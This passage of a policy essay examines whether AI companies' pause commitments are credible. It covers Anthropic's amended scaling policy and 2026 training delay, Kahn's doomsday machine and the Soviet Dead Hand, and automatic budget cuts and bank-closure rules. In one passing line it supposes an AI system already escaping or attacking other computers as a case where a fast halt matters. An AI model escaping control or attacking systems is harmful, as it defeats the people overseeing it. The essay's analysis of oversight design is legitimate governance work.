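This argument resembles the payoff tables for the race between two developers, where a developer that halts alone gets its worst result. But those tables include only the developer's own gains and losses, and Anthropic makes the stronger claim that halting alone could also make the world less safe. That claim depends on whether Anthropic is more careful than the companies that would overtake it, and on whether a public halt would lead rivals or governments to act, which was one of the original hopes for the policy.

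### The promises that remain

An appendix to the new policy sets out when Anthropic would still delay for safety. Most of the promises apply when Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI itself. The last row of the table below is not in the appendix but follows from the other rows.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
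|---|---|
| Anthropic is clearly ahead of every competitor | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
| All competitors with highly capable models can make such an argument | To delay until it matches or exceeds their reduction of risk |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
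| Competitors are close behind, and at least one has weak safeguards | No promise to delay |

The last situation is the one Anthropic thought likely enough to prepare for, and the one in which a developer would lose the most to competitors by stopping. The second row is more useful because it suits a race in which each developer would halt if it trusted the others to do so. Rivals learn from it that strong safeguards on their side will not leave them at a disadvantage. But it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Anthropic judges the evidence. Anthropic concedes in the appendix that it will often not know whether a situation applies and will have to use its best judgment.

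In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances, and its policy now adds that it would "strongly consider" doing so. This gives outsiders some idea of the company's attitude, but no test result would oblige it to pause.

The company also had trouble defining "highly capable". Version 3.0 set the threshold at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the average pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. In April Anthropic explained that it meant twice the progress in AI capabilities, not twice the productivity of researchers. In July it revised the threshold again. Suppose that AI progress would have slowed to half its old rate without AI tools, but the tools keep it at the old rate. Under version 3.4, this does not cross the threshold, even though progress is twice as fast as it would have been without the tools, because progress as a whole has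 not accelerated. Anthropic admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether a risk assessment is adequate and whether development may go ahead. If they rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the risk other companies already create, they need approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. This extra check is sensible because a company under competitive pressure would find that argument especially tempting.

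The same two people propose amendments to Anthropic's policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. A new version may take effect on the day the company publishes it, so the policy has no delay like the one Kydland and Prescott suggested for new economic rules.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

There is a fairly strong case that Anthropic went back on its promise. The old policy required it to keep the risks from its own models acceptably low whatever other developers did, so competition was no excuse. Anthropic also says it recognized, when it wrote the first version, that one company might be unable to achieve some of the later safeguards alone. It made the promise anyway, hoping that governments would step in by the time those safeguards were needed, and withdrew it when they had not.

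In Anthropic's defense, it had always said it would revise the policy. It published the new text and its reasons, and it made the change before reaching the levels whose requirements it expected to be unable to meet. If a policy states how its maker may change it, a change made in that way is not a breach. Even so, people who took a job at Anthropic, or opposed a stricter law, because they expected a unilateral pause can no longer count on one.

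Amendment may be a bigger threat to a promise than outright breach. A fine of 6 was enough to make Larkmoor halt when the danger was real, because halting then cost it 30 and continuing cost 31. Suppose Larkmoor can amend its policy before the trigger fires, and that an orderly amendment with a thoughtful explanation costs it only 2 in reputation instead of 5. The fine no longer applies, even if it is raised to 60, because the company has not broken any rule in force. Larkmoor still bears 20 in harm, so amending and continuing costs it 22. That is less than the 30 for halting, so it continues. An outsider who wants the promise to hold also has to make amendment expensive or slow.

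Karnofsky's primer defends such policies as "experimenting and prototyping", a way for companies to find out which tests and safeguards are practical before governments write rules. This defense does not require the policies to be unbreakable. By that standard, Anthropic's policy achieved a good deal. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build its classifiers, and notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require developers to publish frameworks of this kind, and GovAI describes the companies' frameworks as a foundation for these laws.

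This is a good reason for companies to write if-then commitments and for others to welcome them, but it doesn't justify relying on companies to follow through. A regulator who knows that a policy is a prototype should expect the company to change it when a requirement proves impractical, and a company will almost always consider it impractical to stop work for months.

### Halts that no rule required

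In the same year, OpenAI and Anthropic each chose to stop some of their work. OpenAI's pause lasted two weeks in the summer. In November, Anthropic postponed its next model's pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that pretraining would not begin until at least January.

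On November 30, Amodei announced the delay of at least six weeks. It was meant to improve the company's security and the model's alignment, meaning how well the model's behavior fits human values and intentions. No specific incident or concern prompted the decision, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026).

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei explaining that the company had recently decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it had at the time. This resembles an if-then commitment that a company makes and applies at almost the same time. The people who set the standard also judged that they had not met it, and they will judge when they have.

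Amodei calls the delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had just raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record, so it could probably afford to wait more easily than a company short of cash. But its new shareholders might have preferred that it not wait.

A better reputation may make up for some of what a company loses by such a decision. Amodei says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that when he asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down, those companies become much more interested in the practice. If this is right, reputation has some influence even when customers and regulators are not paying attention. But it works best for practices that rivals can copy without losing much, unlike a six-week delay.

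Anthropic also adopted its 14-day waiting period as an experiment. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has used a model of AI progress to estimate how much delay each measure would cause. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives a median estimate that the pretraining delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two to three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimated effect of the 14-day wait is much larger if Anthropic keeps to it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four.

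A six-week delay can have so little effect because Anthropic postponed one training run without stopping its research. Its staff and existing models can go on finding better methods, and the run will presumably benefit from them when it starts. Gould and Bostock find that a 14-day waiting period puts off superintelligence by 37 days. The total delay exceeds 14 days, perhaps because the wait applies to every new model and slows the process by which each model helps to build the next. They say the effect is not larger because research continues during the wait with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so their result does not independently confirm Lifland's.

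Lifland's figures are consistent with Amodei's description of the delay. A six-week delay may use up a large part of Anthropic's lead even if it postpones dangerous AI by only a few days. The estimates also do not include the benefits of what Anthropic does with the time. If better security prevents someone from stealing the model, the delay could be worthwhile even if it did not slow AI development.

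They do suggest that the waiting period, the more useful measure, is also the harder one to keep. Anthropic had to decide on the pretraining delay only once, but it has to keep the waiting period with every new model. As models improve, two weeks of a new model's help with research should become more valuable, so the company would be giving up the most toward the end, when a rival might be about to overtake it.

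Amodei's broader promise, to stop if Anthropic no longer believed it could build AI safely, depends on a belief held by the people who would have to stop. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei asserts, but doesn't really argue, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If Amodei does not say what supports the belief, outsiders cannot tell what evidence would change it.

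### Would an automatic rule have held?

Automatic enforcement alone would not have preserved Anthropic's pause commitment. The company did not report that a trigger had fired and that it had trained anyway; it changed the policy first. Even if a machine had ended training whenever a result exceeded the policy's limit, the board could have changed the limit. To preserve the original pause, someone would also have had to take away the board's power to amend the policy.

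If Anthropic had made its first policy impossible to change in 2023, the threshold for autonomous replication would have remained in force even after the company concluded that it was too low. A trigger tied to the quick biology tests would have fired by now, since the models pass most of them, although passing cannot establish that a model is dangerous. A trigger tied to laboratory trials would have relied on results for models that were already out of date. Anthropic also could not have made later improvements to the policy. Version 2.0 added a threshold for AI that could greatly accelerate AI research, and version 3.2 let the trust request an outside review.

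An unchangeable policy would have constrained Anthropic least at level 4 and above, where the company eventually retreated. The first policy described level 3 in detail, and Anthropic did put the level 3 safeguards in place, though after amending them. It left the higher levels largely undefined, so an automatic trigger would have had nothing to measure. An unchangeable policy could have held Anthropic to its deadline for defining the tests for each new level, but the company could have met that deadline with an undemanding definition, as it says it could have done in 2026.

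A defender of automatic enforcement can fairly reply that this only shows how badly a first draft works when nobody can correct it, and that a better design would allow some amendments or start with a narrower promise. No frontier company has tried that, so Anthropic's experience doesn't show whether it would have worked, but it does suggest that such a promise would be hard to get. Anthropic could promise a pause in 2023 partly because it could take the promise back, and it might have promised much less otherwise.

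We learn little about this from the voluntary halts either. Executives will sometimes accept weeks of delay that no rule requires, which is more than we would expect if companies simply sought profit. But Anthropic chose when to halt and for how long, about six weeks, and it can resume training whenever it is satisfied. An automatic trigger might have forced it to stop for a year, just as a competitor was about to release a better model.

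## What does the doomsday machine teach about removing choice?

No frontier company has tried a trigger that it could not cancel, so most of the thinking about such triggers comes from nuclear strategy. A threat to retaliate has the same weakness as a promise to halt. Once an attack has happened, the victim may gain nothing by killing millions of people in return, and an attacker who foresees this may not believe the threat. Some strategists therefore asked what would happen if retaliation were automatic and required no human decision.

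### Kahn's ideal deterrent

Herman Kahn, a strategist at the RAND Corporation, described the doomsday machine in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), which *Air Force Magazine* later excerpted as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). Kahn imagines spending about $10 billion on a device that can destroy all human life. It sits deep underground, connected to a computer and to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the computer sets off the device.

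Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents, and controllable, according to the Hudson Institute, a think tank he helped found. No deterrent could be more frightening than the doomsday machine. It is inexorable because an enemy can't reach it or scare anyone out of using it. It is persuasive because a Soviet leader doesn't have to guess how an American president would feel after the fifth bomb. It is also cheap for something that might replace most of a country's other defenses.

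The risk of an accident is harder to judge. Requiring five explosions to trigger the machine gives some protection against a single accidental one, but Kahn sets aside coding errors, which he calls "an important technical consideration".

He rejected the machine because nobody could control it. He wrote that if deterrence fails, the machine "kills too many people and kills them too automatically", and nobody can intervene. He also objected to a version that leaders could reliably control, since he thought no government would pay billions to give a few individuals that power over the whole world.

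Better deterrence might not be worth the greater harm if it fails, as some invented numbers show. Suppose an ordinary arsenal has a 2 percent chance of failing to prevent a war that would kill 100 million people, for an expected 2 million deaths. The doomsday machine cuts the chance of failure to 0.1 percent, but a failure kills everyone, which in 1960 meant about 3 billion people. The expected toll is 3 million deaths, so the machine is worse even though it is 20 times less likely to fail.

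Kahn also imagined using the machine against lesser provocations. The United States would publish a detailed list of forbidden acts, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected the Soviets committing one. He expected the Soviets to build their own machine with their own list, and the first paragraph of each list would probably forbid the other side's machine. So two automatic systems can be unworkable together even if each follows its own rules perfectly.

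### The announcement on Monday

A doomsday machine deters only an enemy who knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, a rogue American general sends bombers to attack the Soviet Union. The Soviet ambassador then reveals that his country has just installed a device that will respond to any nuclear attack by poisoning the whole planet. When Dr. Strangelove asks why the Soviets didn't tell anyone, the ambassador explains that they were going to announce it at Monday's party congress (Thompson, 2009, *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*). Because the machine was still secret, the Soviets took on all of its risk without deterring anyone.

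Announcing the machine may not be enough to deter an enemy, though. A country that only pretended to have one would get the same deterrence, if people believed it, without any risk of blowing up the world. The enemy therefore has reason to suspect a bluff and demand an inspection, which the owner has reason to refuse in case the enemy learns how to disable the machine.

### Threatening a risk

In a chapter called "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance", Schelling described a way to make threats more credible without a doomsday machine. He later illustrated the idea with two arguing climbers roped together at the edge of a crevasse, according to History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance*. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, because both would die. But one of them can start dancing closer to the edge. The threat works if the other climber believes the dancer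 will accept a higher risk of an accident than she will. Another version of the story on History News Network suggests that a threat to take a 60 percent chance of going over might be credible where a threat of certain death is not.

In international politics the risk can be much smaller. Suppose an island is worth 50 to country A, which owns it, and 20 to country B, which wants it. Each would lose 1,000 in a nuclear war. If A threatens certain war over the island, B has no reason to believe it, since A would lose 1,000 to avoid losing 50.

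But suppose A can try to get the island back with a response, such as a naval blockade, that has a 3 percent chance of getting out of hand and leading to war. A would lose 30 on average by responding, which is less than the 50 it would lose by doing nothing, so B can believe A would do it. B would gain at most 20 by seizing the island and lose about 30 on average from the risk of war, so it leaves the island alone. With these numbers, the threat works if the risk is between about 2 and 5 percent. Below 2 percent, B might risk seizing the island, and above 5 percent, A would rather give it up.

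The risk has to be partly outside A's control. If A could always call off the war at the last moment, B would expect A to do so. Schelling's threat is therefore partly automatic, like the doomsday machine, but a person still decides whether to take the risk, and most of the time nothing terrible happens.

### The Soviet Dead Hand

The Soviet Union came closer to building Kahn's machine than the United States did. Its Perimeter system, also called the Dead Hand, came online in 1985. Thompson's description of Perimeter draws heavily on Valery Yarynich, a former Soviet colonel who helped build the system.

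Perimeter is normally dormant until a high official switches it on in a crisis. It then monitors seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it finds them, it checks whether communication links to the General Staff's war room still work. If they do, and there are no further signs of attack for probably 15 minutes to an hour, the system shuts down, on the assumption that someone is still alive to order a response. If the links are dead, it transfers launch authority to whoever is on duty in a protected bunker. That could be a government minister or a 25-year-old officer. If this person decides to launch, command missiles take off and radio launch orders to the surviving weapons.

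Of the five steps of a halt, Perimeter automated the measurement, the judgment and most of the execution, but a person still gave the order. Yarynich stressed that the people in the bunker *can* launch, and that before 1985 the high command had rejected several designs that needed no human. Thompson doubts that this choice means much, since a soldier trained to follow checklists would be alone underground with evidence that his country had been destroyed. Yarynich could not say whether he would push the button.

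Other insiders disagree about whether someone had to push a button to launch the missiles. Varfolomei Korobushin (1992), a former deputy chief of staff of the Soviet rocket forces, told an American interviewer that the system would launch all remaining missiles without anyone pushing a button, although it was switched on only in a crisis. Nine months later Viktor Surikov, a missile engineer, told the same interviewer that he and his subordinates had designed the automatic trigger and that two senior officials had approved it. But he said Marshal Akhromeev then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and it "was never realized". The interview is in Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995), *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*.

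In *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009), General Danilevich said that the Soviets had explored automatic systems but stopped developing them because they were too dangerous and unreliable. Several other interviewees said that the automatic trigger was deployed. The records of Korobushin's and Surikov's interviews are based on notes, and some of the conflict may come from people using one name for both the command missiles and the automatic trigger. Most later accounts describe a system with a person in the bunker. Even the witnesses who thought the trigger was automatic agreed that somebody had to turn the system on first.

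The United States pursued the same goal by relying on people. Blair (1993) writes that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. For three decades, the country also kept aircraft in the air with crews who could order a launch. Thompson says that it had most of the parts for an automatic system but never combined them because it feared an accident. Delegating launch authority is much like giving an outsider control over a halt, since it moves the decision to someone else without abolishing it.

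The Soviets kept Perimeter secret from the Americans, which looks like the mistake in *Dr. Strangelove*. Thompson reports that even the Soviet Union's lead arms negotiator did not know about it, and neither did George Shultz, who was secretary of state for most of Reagan's presidency. The Soviets kept it secret partly because they feared the Americans would learn how to disable it. But Yarynich and another former official, Alexander Zheleznyakov, told Thompson it was also secret because it was meant to restrain the Soviet leaders themselves.

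By late 1983, American missiles in Germany had cut the expected warning of an attack to 10 or 15 minutes. A Soviet leader who saw something ambiguous on radar might feel that he had to launch at once or lose the ability to retaliate. With Perimeter, he could switch on the system and wait, knowing that retaliation would still be possible if the attack was real and destroyed Moscow. If the radar had picked up a flock of geese, the system would stand down. Zheleznyakov said the point was "to cool down all these hotheads and extremists".

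This explanation comes from people with some reason to present the system favorably, one of whom helped to build it. If the explanation is right, Perimeter is the closest nuclear parallel to a halt that binds its owner. But it left the leaders free to launch whenever they liked. It gave them a reason to wait by making it less dangerous to mistake a real attack for a false alarm.

### An American Dead Hand

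*America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) proposed that the United States consider an automated system of its own, mainly because presidents might get less warning of an attack. In the missile age, a president had roughly 30 minutes' warning of land-based missiles and 15 minutes' warning of submarine-launched ones. Hypersonic cruise missiles might leave six minutes, and stealthy cruise missiles might arrive without warning.

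Under their proposal, the president would choose responses to various kinds of attack in advance. An AI system would then detect an attack, select the approved response that fits, and direct it. This would go further than Perimeter because the system would choose the response based on its own assessment of the incoming threat. Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, pointed to "eerie similarities" with the Soviet design.

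Lowther and McGiffin were more tentative than their title suggests. They considered three alternatives: forces that could survive a surprise attack, a policy of striking first on warning, and weapons that would leave adversaries equally little time to respond, which might persuade them to agree to arms control. They also admitted that AI often fails, and that a system could not learn from repeated nuclear wars the way a program learns the board game Go from repeated games.

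In his reply, *Whither Skynet?*, O'Brien (2019) disputes that warning times have changed so much. He argues that hypersonic gliders give leaders more time than ordinary intercontinental missiles because they are slower over long distances, and that Washington has been vulnerable to cruise missiles from submarines for decades. America's own missile submarines would also survive a strike on the capital.

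O'Brien's main objection to automation is that the system would have to act on unreliable evidence. In a crisis, an enemy has every reason to feed false data to the sensors, and the fighting may destroy many of them before any nuclear attack, whereas both players in a game of Go can see every stone. A system that reacts strongly to gaps in the data could start a war by mistake, but he asks how a system that ignores them would do any better than the people it replaces. He adds that a computer can't be held accountable, and instead suggests mobile command posts, sealed orders for submarine captains, or restoring mid-air refueling to the president's plane.

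O'Brien does favor automating intelligence analysis. In 1962, American intelligence had photographs of a Soviet cargo ship loading at a naval base known to store nuclear warheads, and later of the same ship unloading in Cuba. Analysts did not connect the photographs until January 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Software that connected them in time could have helped leaders who were considering an invasion, while leaving the decision to them.

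O'Brien seems to have the stronger argument. If the problem is that leaders may die or run out of time, better protection and delegation address it with less risk. Very few halts in AI development also have to happen within six minutes. A training run takes weeks or months, and even OpenAI's alarm procedure allows staff 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. The argument from speed is stronger for shutting down a system that is already escaping or attacking other computers.

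### Soldiers as tripwires

In military usage, a tripwire is a force too small to stop an attack or slow it much. It is supposed to deter an attacker because its soldiers' deaths would draw in the larger power that sent them. Schelling's example was West Berlin, where 7,000 American troops could not have beaten the Soviet army but could, he wrote, die in a way that "guarantees that the action cannot stop there".

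A president whose soldiers have died can still decide to do nothing, even though the word "tripwire" suggests a mechanism. The deaths only make doing nothing more embarrassing and unpopular, so this kind of tripwire works like the reputational penalty for breaking a promise.

Reiter and Poast (2021) argue in *The Truth About Tripwires* that the penalty is often too weak. After the deaths of American peacekeepers in Beirut in 1983 and Mogadishu in 1993, the public did not demand a wider intervention, and the United States eventually withdrew. German attacks on two American destroyers in October 1941 killed 126 Americans, but Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. One survey experiment found that people disapproved more of a president who backed down from a threat if 20 Americans had died, but the only experiments to test forward-deployed troops directly found limited effects or none.

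An attacker may also strike when it expects a response, if it can win before the response arrives. When Kim Il Sung asked Stalin to support an invasion of South Korea in March 1949, Stalin wanted to know how many American troops were there. Kim said as many as 20,000, and Stalin refused, partly because those troops would interfere. By September, North Korea estimated only 500 to 2,400 were left, and American officials privately called the reduced force a "trip-wire". Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, after Kim assured him it would be over within days.

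The threat failed to deter the invasion, even though the United States did intervene that summer. Reiter and Poast conclude that a country should send enough troops to change who would win a local fight. They concede that their evidence does not show the troop cuts alone caused the invasion, and Stalin also had political reasons for wanting a war.

They also question whether the tripwire worked in Berlin, because Soviet archives show no plan to invade the western half of the city. A defender of tripwires could reply that the garrison may be why there was no plan. The dissertation *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018) is more favorable, arguing that even a small force limits the defender's choices through nationalism. Korea seems to deserve more weight than Berlin here, since the records on Korea show that Stalin asked about the troops.

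AI developers could exploit slow enforcement, as Stalin hoped to. If Larkmoor expects regulators to take two months to order a halt, it may hurry to finish training first. Once it has the model's weights, an order to stop training achieves much less. Even a halt that is certain to happen may come too late unless it is triggered early, which is a reason for the safety buffer that Anthropic dropped in 2024.

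### How far does the analogy go?

A deterrent succeeds if it never fires. Kahn could imagine an unlimited punishment because the point was that nobody would ever incur it. As *Credible Commitments* explains, whoever makes a deterrent threat sets the tripwire and then leaves the opponent to decide whether to cross it. But an AI company approaches its own trigger through its ordinary work, and if its models keep improving, the trigger will probably fire eventually, so the consequences have to be bearable.

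The nuclear arguments apply much better to the penalty for overriding a halt, which does succeed if nobody ever incurs it. Schelling's advice to threaten something moderate still seems right here. A law that would destroy Larkmoor for training one day too long would be frightening, but a regulator would probably hesitate to apply it, and Larkmoor would know that. The extra fine of 6 that was enough to make Larkmoor halt would be more credible than one of 6,000.

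Secrecy does less harm with an automatic halt than with automatic retaliation, because a halt restrains its owner rather than punishing a rival. A secret halt would still stop a dangerous training run, but it would not reassure a regulator or persuade a rival to stop. Threats to sabotage a rival's AI projects are closer to the nuclear case.

Taking the choice away from an AI company is also harder. Perimeter was designed to take over when the leaders were dead or cut off, and it would finish its work soon afterwards. An automatic halt has to hold for weeks or months against executives who are alive, own the equipment and want to turn it back on. They can pay engineers to get around a lock, lobby for an exemption, or rent other chips. A designer who wants the halt to be inexorable has to deal with all of these problems, while Kahn could avoid them by burying his machine.

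The biggest difference is that a halt can usually be reversed. A company can save a training run and continue it later, whereas nobody can recall a missile launched on a false alarm. This removes much of Kahn's objection to automatic systems. Halting Larkmoor is worthwhile for society whenever the chance of real danger is above 15 percent, so a trigger that was right only one time in five would still be worth obeying. The case for automation is weaker when a halt does lasting damage, for example if a hospital depends on the system or a rival takes a lead that the company never closes.

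Reversibility also makes a halt less credible. Executives can argue for a restart every day that the run is stopped, and anyone who can correct a false trigger can also give in to them. Kahn's requirements that a deterrent be controllable and inexorable therefore conflict in AI as well, although an AI company can safely give up more control than a nuclear power can.

If Yarynich and Zheleznyakov described Perimeter's purpose correctly, the system suggests a way to ease the conflict. When a leader loses less by waiting, it takes less force to make him wait. If Larkmoor's rivals had agreed to halt too, and this reduced what Larkmoor loses by halting from 30 to 24, it would halt without a fine or a machine, because it would lose 25 by continuing.

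## Do automatic rules survive in other fields once they become costly?

A legislature can repeal almost any rule it has made, whereas nobody could have reached Kahn's machine once it was underground. Stock exchanges have automatic trading halts, and UN sanctions on Iran returned under a similar kind of rule. But American budget cuts and bank closures probably show most clearly what happens when an automatic rule becomes costly. The law has required both several times, and official reviewers have recorded who tried to cancel them and who succeeded.

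### Threatening Congress with cuts

In 1985 the federal deficit was $212 billion, and President Reagan and the two houses of Congress disagreed about how to reduce it. The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act, which Reagan signed that December, set a maximum deficit for each year without settling that disagreement. The maximum started at $171.9 billion for 1986 and reached zero in 1991, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011).

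Each August, two budget offices forecast the deficit for the coming year. If the forecast exceeded the limit by more than a set margin, $10 billion in most years, the president had to order cuts to bring the deficit down to the limit. Half of the cuts came from defense and half from other programs, with a uniform percentage cut within each half. Social Security, Medicaid and some other programs were exempt. Congress could avoid the cuts by passing its own savings before mid-October, and it could suspend the limits in a recession.

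Phil Gramm, one of the senators behind the law, later testified that the aim was to use the threat of the cuts to "force compromise and action", never to trigger them. Few people would have chosen such cuts for their own sake, because a program that Congress had already trimmed could lose the same percentage as one it had allowed to grow.

*Budget Sequesters* (Keith 2004) traces what happened to the first three cuts in this table. The fourth was due in the fall of 1990.

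| Budget year | Automatic cut | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $11.7 billion | It took full effect |
| 1988 | $20.0 billion | A budget agreement replaced it after two months |
| 1990 | $16.1 billion | A later law reduced it to $4.55 billion |
| 1991 | $83.4 billion | A budget agreement replaced both the cut and the system |

In the first three of these years, the deficit still exceeded its limit by an average of about $60 billion. Compliance depended only on the forecast, so Congress could meet a limit by selling assets or moving payments outside the forecast period.

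In 1987 Congress also raised the deficit limit for 1988 from $108 billion to $144 billion and the limit for 1989 from $72 billion to $136 billion, and it postponed the deadline for a balanced budget to 1993. The Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, notes that Congress and the president could then avoid an automatic cut for 1989 with very little deficit reduction.

A large agreement finally came in 1990, probably in part because the threat of automatic cuts made failure so unattractive. The forecast deficit for 1991 was $147.3 billion, against a limit of $64 billion, so the law would have cut defense programs by 34.7 percent and others by 31.6 percent. President George H. W. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed to reduce deficits by $500 billion over five years, but their agreement also ended the fixed deficit limits.

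### Who may carry out an automatic cut?

The original law relied on an official to apply the deficit limit, although such a limit looks like something a computer could enforce. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, reviewed the two offices' forecasts, settled the figures and told the president exactly what to cut. The law's defenders told the U.S. Supreme Court that this work was essentially mechanical.

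The court disagreed in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). It held that the Comptroller General had to judge facts and interpret the law to calculate the cuts, and that this amounted to executing the law. Congress may not give that job to an officer it can remove.

Congress had chosen the Comptroller General because it distrusted the president's budget office, and a lower court doubted that the automatic cuts would have passed without this protection. If a court struck down the procedure, the law's fallback allowed the cuts only if Congress passed a resolution and the president signed it, so enforcement would depend on a new vote by the people the rule was supposed to bind. In 1987 Congress made the cuts automatic again by giving the final say to the director of the president's budget office.

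A law that tied AI halts to test results would also need someone to decide whether the results required a halt. Legislators, the executive branch and the companies might each object to the others' choice for that role, and a court might reject whoever they agreed on.

### The cuts of 2013

Congress tried the same kind of threat again in 2011. The Budget Control Act capped annual appropriations, saving roughly $1 trillion over ten years, and required a committee of members of Congress to find at least $1.2 trillion more. *Frequently Asked Questions about Sequestration under the Budget Control Act of 2011* describes the automatic cuts as a last resort, meant to push the committee toward a compromise. The committee failed to reach one, and the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, another think tank, expected the automatic cuts due in January 2013 to reduce that year's funding by about $120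 billion.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act of 2011* records that Congress postponed the cuts until March 1 and cancelled the first two months of them. Congress then let the rest take effect. Funding for programs that depend on annual appropriations fell from $1,043 billion in 2012 to $986 billion in 2013, according to the House Budget Committee Democratic Staff's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sequestration* (2015).

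Congress provided relief within a year, passing a law in December 2013 that raised funding for 2014 and 2015. Laws in 2015, 2018 and 2019 each raised the caps for two more years. The Congressional Research Service (2018) put the combined caps for 2018 at $138 billion above those for 2017. A later edition of its report, *The Budget Control Act*, found that these laws had increased the deficit in every year from 2013 to 2021, after which the caps expired.

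Even so, Congress had to include provisions to offset the cost in the first two laws that eased the cuts. The December 2013 law extended automatic cuts to some benefit programs by two years, through 2023, so Congress got its relief immediately and left some of the cuts to a future Congress. The 2015 deal also added $16 billion in war funding, which did not count toward the caps. CSIS, a defense think tank, notes that half of this went to the nondefense side of the budget.

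### Why Congress distrusted bank supervisors

From 1980 to 1994, 2,912 American banks and savings and loan institutions closed or needed financial help, at a cost of $197.6 billion. Supervisors had often let troubled institutions keep operating in the hope that they would grow out of their problems. This was dangerous because deposit insurance let the owners of a nearly insolvent bank gamble with insured deposits, keep any profits and leave the insurance fund to cover the losses. *Evaluation of Prompt Regulatory Action Implementation* (2011), a report by the inspectors general of three federal agencies, describes this history.

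*Bank Supervision* (1991), a report by Congress's audit agency, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined 72 banks that were struggling to meet minimum capital standards. A bank's capital is roughly what its owners would have left after the bank paid its debts, so capital absorbs losses before the insurance fund has to. The report found that in about half the cases, supervision neither improved the bank's capital nor corrected the causes of the problem. Supervisors had wide discretion and preferred to work informally with the banks.

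GAO proposed a series of tripwires. The first would have forced supervisors to act against unsafe practices at banks that still looked healthy, because by the time capital ran low it was often too late. Supervisors replied that they needed to consider each bank's circumstances, and they doubted that anyone could measure something like management quality. GAO thought this was possible, and said its plan would reduce discretion without eliminating it.

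Later in 1991 Congress enacted prompt corrective action, a set of rules that tie required steps to a bank's capital ratios. A bank whose capital falls below 8 percent of its risk-weighted assets must stop paying dividends, limit its growth and submit a plan to restore its capital. Most of these restrictions apply immediately, without an order from a supervisor. If the bank's tangible equity, a stricter measure, falls to 2 percent of assets, supervisors generally must appoint a receiver or conservator within 90 days. They can extend the deadline only if the bank's main regulator and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) agree and record their reasons.

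The 1991 law also included a version of GAO's earlier tripwire. It required supervisors to set numerical standards for things such as earnings and loan quality, and to take formal action against banks that missed them. In 1994, after concerns about the burden on banks, Congress dropped the requirement for numerical standards, and supervisors issued broad guidelines instead.

### What happened after 2008 and 2023

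The closure rule held up well in the financial crisis. Of the 117 banks that fell to the 2 percent level between January 2006 and March 2010, supervisors closed 105 within 90 days and the other 12 within 129 days. The supervisors told the inspectors general that a clear line was useful because bankers and state officials could easily understand it.

But the rule did not protect the insurance fund. GAO's *Bank Regulation* (2011) found that all 270 banks that failed after going through prompt corrective action caused losses to the fund. As a share of assets, these losses were about as large as those from failed banks that had never gone through the process.

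The main problem was that a bank's capital falls only after its loans have gone bad and the bank has admitted it. Examiners gave failed banks one of the two worst ratings a median of 275 days before failure, but the banks' capital fell below the threshold a median of only 107 days before. Of 108 failed banks that the inspectors general checked, 20 went straight from adequate capital to the 2 percent level.

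Supervisors with discretion usually saw the danger months before the automatic trigger fired, but they often did little about it. More than 80 percent of the failed banks had been on a watch list, on average for more than a year, yet GAO found many cases in which supervisors took no enforcement action or acted only in the last days.

Supervisors were slow again before Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank failed in March 2023, at an estimated cost to the fund of $22.5 billion. Silicon Valley Bank's assets grew 198 percent from 2019 to 2021, compared with 33 percent at similar banks, according to GAO's *Bank Supervision* (2024). The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, had repeatedly raised concerns and began an informal enforcement action in July 2022, but had not completed it when the bank failed. The FDIC did not substantially downgrade Signature until the day before it failed,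 according to GAO's *Bank Regulation* (April 2023).

Federal Reserve officials told GAO that more specific criteria could leave examiners little room to respond to new risks. This is a reasonable argument in general, but in this case the examiners had noticed the risks, had room to respond, and still didn't act in time.

GAO had recommended in 2011 that regulators consider triggers based on signs other than capital, which they did, but they adopted none. In 2012 the Federal Reserve proposed a rule for early intervention at large bank holding companies but never finished it. GAO then asked Congress to consider requiring such triggers. According to GAO, Congress had not acted by February 2026.

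### What makes a rule hard to repeal

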